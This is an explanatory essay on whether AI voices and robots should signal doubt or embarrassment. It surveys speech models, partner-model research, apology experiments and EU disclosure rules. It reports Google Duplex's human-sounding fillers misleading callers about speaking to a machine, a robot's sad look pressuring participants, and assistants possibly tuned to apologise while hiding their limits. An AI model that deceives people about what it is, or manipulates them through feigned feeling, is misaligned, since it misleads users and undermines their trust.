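X is the question, such as whether a visitor is looking for the owner. U is a list of other uncertainties that may have caused the uncertainty about X. H(X) is the entropy, the same measure of spread as in semantic entropy, but calculated from the probabilities the system gives to the possible answers.

The same doubt can need different remedies depending on its cause. If two visitors are standing in front of the head and one clearly says yes, the system may not know which of them is looking for the owner because it cannot tell who spoke. Asking them to speak up would not help. The system can instead use its gaze, expression, posture and words to show the cause of its doubt, and direct them at the person best placed to help.

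Pejsa and colleagues hand-coded the rules for choosing these behaviours and illustrated the system with a record of one conversation. Their paper therefore shows that a machine can connect its expressions to a real measure of doubt, but not that visitors understood the expressions or resolved misunderstandings faster. An agent can also ask clarifying questions when it is unsure. Venkatakrishnan, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) studied one that does this while guiding people through a sorting task.

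A 2024 project applied the idea to a program's answers rather than to its understanding of the user. In *Natural Expression of a Machine Learning Model's Uncertainty*, researchers collected words and movements that people use when unsure, transferred them to videos of virtual agents, and had online workers rate how uncertain the agents seemed. They then trained a program on the ratings to generate suitable behaviour for an agent. In principle, if a model's confidence score were 60%, the agent could say "maybe" and look away.

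The researchers evaluated how faithful the generated behaviour was and how well the method generalised, but not what users did with the information. Kim and colleagues found that people rely less on written answers that begin "I'm not sure", though it is an open question whether a virtual agent's averted gaze would make anyone check an answer.

### The voices of 2026

Commercial voices can now reproduce much of the timing and expression of ordinary conversation. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex speech model, in ChatGPT in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is talking, though these words show attention rather than doubt.

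GPT-Live-1 passes harder questions to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch), which can search the web or reason for longer. GPT-Live-1 can keep talking until the result arrives, so one model chooses how to fill the wait while another works out the answer.

Developers have been able to build the model into their own products since September. They can set its tone, pace and style with written instructions, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains. The same voice could therefore hesitate often in one company's product and hardly ever in another's, even if both products used the same model to find answers.

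*Dessa*, from the payments company Block, describes a full-duplex model of the same name that was trained only on recordings of human conversation, with no text. In Block's recordings of the model, Dessa laughs mid-sentence, gasps at a surprise, and finishes the sentence when someone forgets the title of a film. Block says of such behaviour, "Nobody taught it that." The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) reported that Dessa was still a research preview in October 2026.

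Other companies offer hesitant voices. TechRadar's *I tried the most realistic AI voice companion ever created* describes a voice from the company Sesame that chuckles, hesitates before answering, and abandons one sentence to start another. Vogent's *Insanely realistic voice agents powered by Sesame* advertises a modified version that adds "um" and "uh" without being instructed to. Vogent sells telephone agents and says it wants them to sound realistic so that people stop hanging up.

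### Does the machine's "um" predict an error?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these voices hesitates more before wrong answers than before right ones. The tests in OpenAI's two announcements cover scientific reasoning, web search, customer service, turn-taking and which voice people prefer to talk to. Some tests include many pauses and corrections, but these are in the user's spoken requests. Block presents Dessa's pauses as part of what makes the conversation feel like talking to a person. Hesitation and error may still be linked, but users have no grounds for assuming that they are.

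A synthetic voice trained on recordings will tend to hesitate where people hesitate. People say "um" before rare words, at the start of long phrases, and when they have many ways to continue. A machine may have no difficulty at these points. It may also state an invented fact fluently, because people in the recordings stated similar facts fluently.

A model's hesitations could still become somewhat linked to its errors without being designed to. A model that has learned to hesitate before unpredictable words might produce "um" more often when no next word is clearly the most likely, and some of its errors probably occur at such moments. But a model can also assign similar probabilities to two correct phrasings, or a high probability to a wrong answer, so only measurement can show how well its hesitations indicate errors.

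Fillers that cover computing time could mislead listeners in a different way. Researchers have proposed that dialogue systems stretch a syllable, break off a word or add a filler when the next piece of information is late, which can gain up to a few seconds. When a person takes a long time to recall a name, the answer is often doubtful. But a long wait from a system such as GPT-Live-1 may mean that the second model is looking something up, and the answer may be more reliable than an instant one to the same question. If the voice said "um" during that wait, a listener could trust the checked answer less than the unchecked one.

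The opposite is also possible. Systems send their hardest questions to the second model, so the slowest answers may be wrong most often. A slow internet connection adds delays unrelated to the question. Similarly, Bellinghausen and colleagues could not separate two possible meanings of their robot's four-second pause, doubt and processing time.

A third possibility is that a developer instructs the voice to say "um" now and then. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and says "um" before a random fifth of its answers. The chance of an error is then 10% with or without the "um". But a listener who assumed the pattern in the earlier Bayes example, with "um" before half of wrong answers and a fifth of right ones, would estimate the chance at about 22% after an "um" and 6.5% after a fluent answer. That listener would waste time on the answers with an "um" and trust the other four fifths too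 much.

To make the filler truthful, a developer would have to connect it to an estimate of the chance of error. In OpenAI's sample code for linking GPT-Live-1 to its coding agent, the agent's answer reaches the voice as text, without a separate confidence score. The agent can include a hedge in the text, but there is no number to determine when the voice should pause or rise in pitch. A developer could add a score and use it to select a cue, provided the estimate is reliable.

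### A test for hesitant voices

Researchers could test whether a voice's fillers are informative by comparing its error rates in answers with and without a filler. They would not need access to the model's internal workings.

1. They collect about 2,000 factual questions with short answers that they can check, ranging from easy to hard, and put them to the system in the same fluent voice.
2. One group of people marks each reply for fillers, pauses and rising pitch without knowing whether the answer is right.
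3. Another group judges whether each answer is right from a transcript with the hesitations removed.
4. The researchers set aside non-answers such as "I don't know", since hesitation has the opposite meaning there in human speech.
5. They calculate the share of wrong answers among those with a filler and among those without.

The table shows an invented result.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
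|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a filler | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20% |
| Without a filler | 160 | 1,440 | 1,600 | 10% |

In this case the filler would be a useful warning, although four out of five answers containing a filler would still be right. The true difference in accuracy would probably lie between 6 and 14 percentage points. With only 200 answers in the same proportions, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the researchers could not rule out that answers with and without fillers were equally accurate.

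A difference in the overall table might only show that the voice hesitates over hard subjects. This would help a listener who did not know the subject was hard, but would add little for one who did. Researchers could check whether fillers are also linked to errors in particular replies by asking each question many times. A speech model's replies vary, so the same question may get "Bern" one time and "um, Zurich" another. If replies to the same question are more often wrong when they contain a filler, the filler reflects something about that particular reply.

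The researchers should repeat the test with the second model switched on and off, and with different style instructions. They could also slow the connection artificially. If the voice then says "um" more often but makes no more mistakes, at least some of its fillers only fill the delay.

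## Whether a machine should show doubt or embarrassment

If a system's voice says "um" more often before wrong answers than before right ones, how much the "um" helps depends on how accurate users already think the system is. People who expect it to be wrong half the time will check its answers anyway. People who think it is almost never wrong may need the warning most, but they may also be the least likely to notice it.

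### How a voice sets expectations

A partner model is a person's working picture of what the other party to a conversation can do. People start from stereotypes, such as those based on age, revise them as they talk, and choose their words accordingly. In experiments that Becker and colleagues describe, people copied the other party's words and way of speaking more closely when they thought that party communicated poorly. They copied computers more than they copied people, and basic systems more than advanced ones.

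Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, looked for the main things people judge when they form a partner model of a machine. They gathered pairs of contrasting words from 21 people and from existing questionnaires, then surveyed 356 users of speech systems. The judgements fell into three groups: how competent and dependable, how human, and how flexible the system seemed. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) presents 18 items that measure much the same three things.

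Trouble starts when users infer competence from a system's human manner, because a system can seem very human without being very competent. Users of Siri and Google Assistant told researchers that the products' marketing, voices and personalities had led them to expect something human-like. *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024) calls the gap between this expectation and the experience a "gulf of expectations". According to Becker and colleagues, people begin by talking to such a device as they would to a person and soon find that it cannot follow what they say. Some then treat it as "little more than a glorified paperweight".

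A lifelike manner may also make a robot's errors more damaging. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had 50 men talk face to face with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. One group met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other group met a motionless Pepper that followed the same script. After two conversations without errors, the robot began making irrelevant remarks, arguing illogically and interrupting.

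Trust fell for both versions, and the robot's influence over the men's choices dropped by more than half. The loss of trust affected those choices only with the expressive robot. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, says expressiveness "raises a bar the robot then fails to clear". But interrupting someone is rude as well as unhelpful, so the result may not apply to a polite assistant that gets a date wrong. The experiment also did not test whether a show of doubt or an apology would have reduced the loss. According to Robohub, the researchers want to examine apologies next.

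### The case for showing incompetence

Becker and colleagues propose that designers close the gulf by letting machines show that they can fail. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People use cues such as voice and wording to judge what the other party to a conversation can do, and adjust their expectations to match.
2. When people talk to one another, signs of uncertainty and embarrassment tell the listener to expect errors.
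3. Voice assistants make errors, but most synthetic voices lack these signs.
4. Users take the missing signs as evidence of competence, so they expect too much and end up disappointed.
5. Assistants should therefore show uncertainty and embarrassment, subtly enough that users can still get things done.

They also criticise vague error messages. When Siri says "I'm sorry I don't know that one", the user can't tell whether it misheard the question, misunderstood it or lacked the answer, and so doesn't know whether to repeat the question, rephrase it or look elsewhere.

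The experiments on partner models support the first premise. The evidence for the second is good for uncertainty but weak for embarrassment, which people usually show after an error, too late to warn anyone. The fourth premise has the least direct support, because Becker and colleagues rely mainly on studies of human-like voices, which differ from robotic ones in many ways besides fluency. A direct test would use one voice with and without hesitations, and ask people beforehand how many questions they expect it to answer correctly.

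The conclusion also requires that the signs appear when an error is likely. Random hesitation might correct an inflated partner model, but it would not help users tell good answers from bad ones. Becker and colleagues want cues that give "honest signals", but the studies of synthetic speech they cite show only that listeners can hear doubt in a voice and that the voice still sounds about as natural. The studies do not show that users' expectations became more accurate.

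### A machine that sounds like a machine

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, thinks designers should stop making speech systems imitate people. *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (Moore, 2019) starts from what he calls the habitability gap, where a speech system can become harder to use as designers make it more flexible, and people fall back on stock phrases and a few functions that work for them.

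Moore's explanation draws on the uncanny valley, the idea that people find an almost human figure eerier than one that is plainly artificial. In his mathematical model of the effect, conflicting cues cause the unease, such as a human voice combined with a machine's limited understanding. He concludes that the least capable part of a system should set the level for all the others, and quotes the designer Bruce Balentine's advice that "it is better to be a good machine than a bad person". In his view, the size of a device should determine the apparent length of its vocal tract, its material should determine the tone of its voice, and its reasoning ability should limit the complexity of its sentences.

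Matthew Aylett and others reach a similar position for different reasons. In *Siri, echo and performance*, Aylett, Cowan and Clark call the uncanny valley "a bankrupt concept" and treat synthetic speech as a performance. An actor chooses a voice to suit a part, whereas the makers of most synthetic voices have imitated someone reading aloud in a neutral style. *The right kind of unnatural* applies this thinking to the choice of a voice for Haru, a robot from the Honda Research Institute. Becker and colleagues summarise the idea as making a robot sound robotic but understandable, so that people can tell from its voice what they are dealing with.

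Becker and colleagues reply that people tend to prefer voices like their own, and that a human manner can put them at ease in settings such as health care and education. *How context shapes the appropriateness of a robot's voice* reports that participants who matched pictures of robots to voices consistently chose different robots for the same vocal feature when the task changed. A voice that suits a robot in one job may therefore seem wrong in another.

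A robotic voice is also the same warning with every answer. It may remind users that they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't show them that the train time is reliable and the platform number is a guess. Moore's rule is hard to apply to a system with uneven abilities. If an assistant converses well and solves difficult problems but sometimes invents a reference, it makes little sense to simplify all its sentences to match what it does worst. The two proposals can be combined, since an assistant with a plainly artificial voice can still say "I'm not sure about the platform".

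### From failed conversations to fluent errors

In 2022, Becker and colleagues described speech systems as generally poor at social conversation and better suited to simple questions and answers. That description no longer fits systems such as GPT-Live-1 and Dessa, which can keep up with ordinary talk. The paper's third premise is also dated, since some systems now hesitate and laugh, though nobody has shown that they do so more often when they are wrong.

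The more serious mismatch in 2026 is between how well an assistant talks and how often its answers are true. Users have more trouble noticing this mismatch. Someone who asked an older assistant for a taxi and got a song knew at once that something had gone wrong. A fluent answer with a wrong date has no obvious sign of the error, so the user's partner model doesn't change.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience how reliable an assistant is. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.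 The table shows how often it then persuaded them.

| Did participants learn the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

People reliably adjusted to the assistant's record only if someone told them the correct answer after each conversation. Trust tended to start high and fall with evidence of errors. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

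The task made errors unusually hard to spot. Each question had two possible answers, and an earlier group of students chose correctly only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. An ordinary assistant also doesn't deliberately argue for the wrong answer. But people often consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, and nobody corrects its mistakes for them afterwards.

People respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid to use an AI tool that drew diagrams. Their average bid was 27 cents if they had seen it make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the tool had failed at easy or hard tasks changed the bids by only a cent or two.

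Learning that AI systems invent facts affects people's trust differently. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a survey in which 49% of people said that encountering false answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large drop had not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example.

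Given these findings, a display of doubt could now alert users to errors they would otherwise never discover, whereas in 2022 it would mainly have spared them a disappointment they were about to have. This strengthens the case for doubt that varies from answer to answer, since constantly appearing incompetent would misrepresent a system that is usually right.

### What embarrassment would claim

Becker and colleagues treat uncertainty and embarrassment as one range of expression, from "confident certainty" to "humiliated bewilderment". A machine that expresses one end of that range makes a very different claim from one that expresses the other.

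A system that estimates a 60% chance of being right and says "probably" is reporting something true about itself, even if it feels no doubt. Researchers can check the estimate by counting how often such answers are right. A system that looks embarrassed implies that it minds having failed and cares what the user thinks, and researchers can't check that with a similar count.

People forgive someone who is embarrassed partly because the display suggests that the person accepts the rule they broke. A blush is convincing because nobody can produce one at will, but a designer can decide when a screen shows one. Even if some future system did feel embarrassment, users could not tell its sincere blush from a programmed one.

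The best argument for a machine showing embarrassment is that doing so has practical uses. *Should Robots Blush?* (Park, Healey and Kaniadakis, 2021) builds on Goffman's view that embarrassment is a normal part of keeping an encounter going. Robots will inevitably make social mistakes. If a robot looked embarrassed, people would know that it had recognised the problem, and they might help it, as they often help an embarrassed person. The robot could then learn from the help.

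Park and colleagues explored this idea through design exercises. They gave visitors to the Design Museum in London paper models to turn into embarrassed robots, and analysed 19 of the results. Some of the robots were embarrassed about a mishap, such as spilling ketchup or arriving late, while others were embarrassed about looking different or were shy. Visitors most often showed the embarrassment through human-like expressions of the eyes or mouth. One person objected, "How is a robot embarrassed if they have no emotions".

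Eight workshop participants, working in groups, designed four more projects. One was a robot press secretary that would sweat when a question embarrassed a political party. Another was a cash machine that would make a sympathetic noise when a customer's account was empty, and melt the card. The exercises produced uses that engineers might not have considered, but they did not measure whether anyone would trust or help such a robot.

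Part of what embarrassment conveys can be true of a machine. If its sensors register a dropped cup, a lowered gaze could mean "I have detected an error", just as a red light might. But people know what a lowered gaze means in a person, and may read the rest of that meaning into the machine's. They may attribute embarrassment to it even without the display. Popular Science's *Why humans feel bad for awkward robots* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people watched human and robot figures stumble in a crowd or walk into a sliding door. Participants felt embarrassed for both, although the human's situation seemed more real to them.

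### Robots that drop eggs and apologise

*Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) studied a robot that seemed sorry. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, 21 people made a pretend omelette with a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Each person worked with three versions of the robot, as if choosing among candidates for a job. Version A was silent and made no mistakes. Version B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried another way of handing it over. Version C did the same but could talk. It asked whether people were ready for each egg, said "I'm sorry" with an exaggerated sad face when it dropped one, and announced that it would try something different. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

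| Version | Satisfaction | Trust | Frustration | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: silent, no mistakes | 2.23 | 2.57 | 2.52 | 6 |
| B: silent, dropped an egg | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0 |
| C: talked, dropped an egg, apologised | 2.76 | 2.66 | 2.23 | 15 |

People were reliably more satisfied with C than with B, and trusted it more, although both robots had dropped an egg. They also preferred C to A, which made no mistakes, even though working with C took about 50% longer and it often failed to recognise their speech. The differences in average ratings between A and C could be due to chance, so people trusted the apologetic C about as much as A, but not clearly more.

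The apology may not be the main reason people chose C. They mainly cited its ability to communicate, and one said that its speech "stopped me wondering what was happening next". A robot that talked people through each step without apologising or looking sad might have done just as well, but Hamacher and colleagues did not test one. Dropping a polystyrene egg also does no harm, and two of the people who chose C said they might pick a silent version for a task at work.

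*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, cites a 2017 study in which a robot's apology made people like it again but did much less to restore their view of its intelligence. This is reasonable, since apologizing does not make a robot more capable.

There is less evidence on robots that laugh off a mistake. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to compare humorous and ordinary apologies from a simulated warehouse robot. They expect humour to restore more trust after a minor error but to lose this advantage, or backfire, after a serious one. People who laugh at their own blunders are received in much the same way. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which a smart speaker made mistakes in online shopping. People preferred a serious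 apology that accepted blame to apologies that were not serious, did not accept blame, or both.

### Is a plain admission enough?

If a plain "I got that wrong" helps as much as a sad face, designers can avoid having a machine claim a feeling. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with three kinds of written apology, each followed by a correction. A bare apology said only "I'm sorry". An explanatory one gave a cause, such as a time-zone mix-up. An empathic one said "I'm so sorry" and described the trouble the user might have had. The 162 participants read about a fictional user, saw the apologies in pairs and chose the better of each pair.

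| Chatbot's error | Most preferred | Second | Least preferred | Reliable differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | Explanatory | Empathic | Bare | All |
| Career advice based on a gender stereotype | Empathic | Explanatory | Bare | Empathic over both others |
| Citation of an article that does not exist | Explanatory | Empathic | Bare | None |

People wanted more than the word "sorry". They preferred an explanation to sympathy after an ordinary factual error, but preferred sympathy when the chatbot had treated someone unfairly. In the cases of unfair treatment, some participants saw the explanation, that the unfairness came from stereotypes in the training data, as an attempt to shift responsibility. Of the people who rejected an empathic apology, about 3% said it seemed too human, and similar numbers found it patronising or grovelling.

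The invented citation is the error that matters most for future reliance on the chatbot. The explanation in that case was that the chatbot produces text from patterns without checking it, which gives users a good reason to verify the next citation too. Yet participants did not reliably prefer this explanation to a bare "I'm sorry". Ashktorab and colleagues measured only which responses participants liked, and an apology that helps people decide what to check may not be the one they like best.

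Harland and colleagues break an apology into 12 parts, which makes it easier to see what a machine can say truthfully. It can acknowledge the error, describe the damage and offer a repair. It can also explain the cause if it has some record of it and does not make up a plausible one. A promise to do better is true only if something will change, so a chatbot that will not remember the conversation should not make one. An expression of regret implies a feeling, but most of what is useful to the person harmed is in the other parts.

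None of the experiments described here tested whether adding a display of shame to a plain, specific admission of error makes people better at relying on the machine's later correct answers and checking its wrong ones. So far, the results for written apologies give designers little reason to add the shame, at least after factual errors.

### Deception and Google Duplex

The best-known dispute about human markers in a machine's speech began in May 2018, when Google demonstrated a system called Duplex. In recorded phone calls, it booked a haircut and spoke to a restaurant about a table. The voice said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing that they were talking to a machine. Critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, objected that Google had added these sounds to deceive the people being called. Google soon said that it would make the system identify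 itself.

Google's engineers wrote in a post about Duplex that the system used "hmm" and "uh" when it joined very different pieces of synthetic speech, and to show that it was still processing. On Clark and Fox Tree's account, announcing a delay is a correct use of "uh". But the salon employee could still wrongly conclude from it that a human was calling.

If people know that a caller is a machine, its "um" doesn't mislead them about who is speaking. But they can still take the "um" for a sign of doubt when it only covers a processing delay. To avoid both kinds of deception, a developer has to disclose that the system is a machine and make its hesitations depend on how likely it is to be wrong.

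### Charm and excuses

A machine that looks sorry can also put pressure on people. At the end of the omelette task, version C asked whether it had done well and got the job. Several participants were visibly uncomfortable. One woman told the robot yes and then chose version A on the questionnaire. One man thought the robot looked sad when he turned it down, although its face had not changed. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" in his notes. If people are reluctant to disappoint a robot over an omelette, they may also be reluctant to report its faults or to tell it that they have not taken their medicine.

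Apologies can also make poor work easier to accept. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), a robot made errors in front of every participant, admitted them and apologised. Afterwards, 84% said they trusted it more, and about as many thought it more reliable. The same share would recommend using robots in high-stakes settings. The paper presents this as support for admitting errors, but it is worrying that participants thought the robot more reliable just after watching it fail. The study did not compare it with a robot that made no errors or did not apologise, so some of the increase may reflect the novelty of talking to a robot.

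Developers have a commercial reason to prefer an assistant that apologises to one that warns users about its limits. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examined which ChatGPT responses predicted whether students would stay engaged in a conversation. Apologies were the strongest positive predictor, while plainly wrong answers and statements about what ChatGPT could not do predicted less engagement. These are only associations, and students who keep working on a problem have more chances to receive an apology. Still, a company that tuned its assistant to keep people talking might end up with one that apologises readily and seldom mentions its limits.

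A defender of expressive machines can reply that tact and charm have the same dangers in people, and nobody concludes that people should stop apologising. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who apologises insincerely risks being found out by someone who knows them, while a company can give the same apology to millions of users at no cost. The reply holds for apologies that carry information, because a user benefits when an assistant says which figure was wrong and corrects it, whatever its tone.

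### Enjoyment and alertness

Human-like speech may also make people less careful in general. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026) describes an analysis of survey answers from 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was not directly linked to lower perceived risk, so the connection was mainly through enjoyment. Chen says that people who feel comfortable with a system "kind of forget about" assessing it.

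The survey can't show which came first, since people who worry little about security may enjoy their assistants more for that reason. It also covered security rather than the correctness of answers, and it did not examine hesitation or apologies separately. Even so, it raises a problem for the proposal to make machines hesitate as people do. A well-placed "um" would warn users about one answer, but it would also make the voice seem more human, and perhaps more enjoyable, in every answer.

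Written hedges avoid much of this problem, as would a spoken "I'm not sure" in a plainly artificial voice. Developers who want natural hesitation could test its effects by giving the same assistant either a fluent or a hesitant voice and counting how many of its errors users catch. They should count the errors in fluent answers separately, because a general loss of alertness would show up there.

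### Rules on disclosure

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. It requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime.

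The date caused some confusion because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment did not change when the Article 50 duties start. One of the few delays concerned the duty to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes that the European Commission published final guidelines on 20 July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*.

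A Duplex-style call to a salon in the EU would now have to begin with some disclosure, because a voice that says "um" convincingly is not obviously a machine. American rules are more piecemeal. In 2018, a few months after the Duplex demonstration, California banned the use of undisclosed bots to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. The ban covers online accounts, so it would not have applied to Duplex's phone calls. A law the state passed in 2025 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

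These rules concern who or what is speaking. Article 50 does not require an assistant's hesitations to match its chance of being wrong, or its apologies to lead to any change. The AI Act separately bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but an "um" added for effect would seldom meet that description. A company can therefore comply with the disclosure rule by announcing that its assistant is an AI, even if the assistant's voice hesitates at random.
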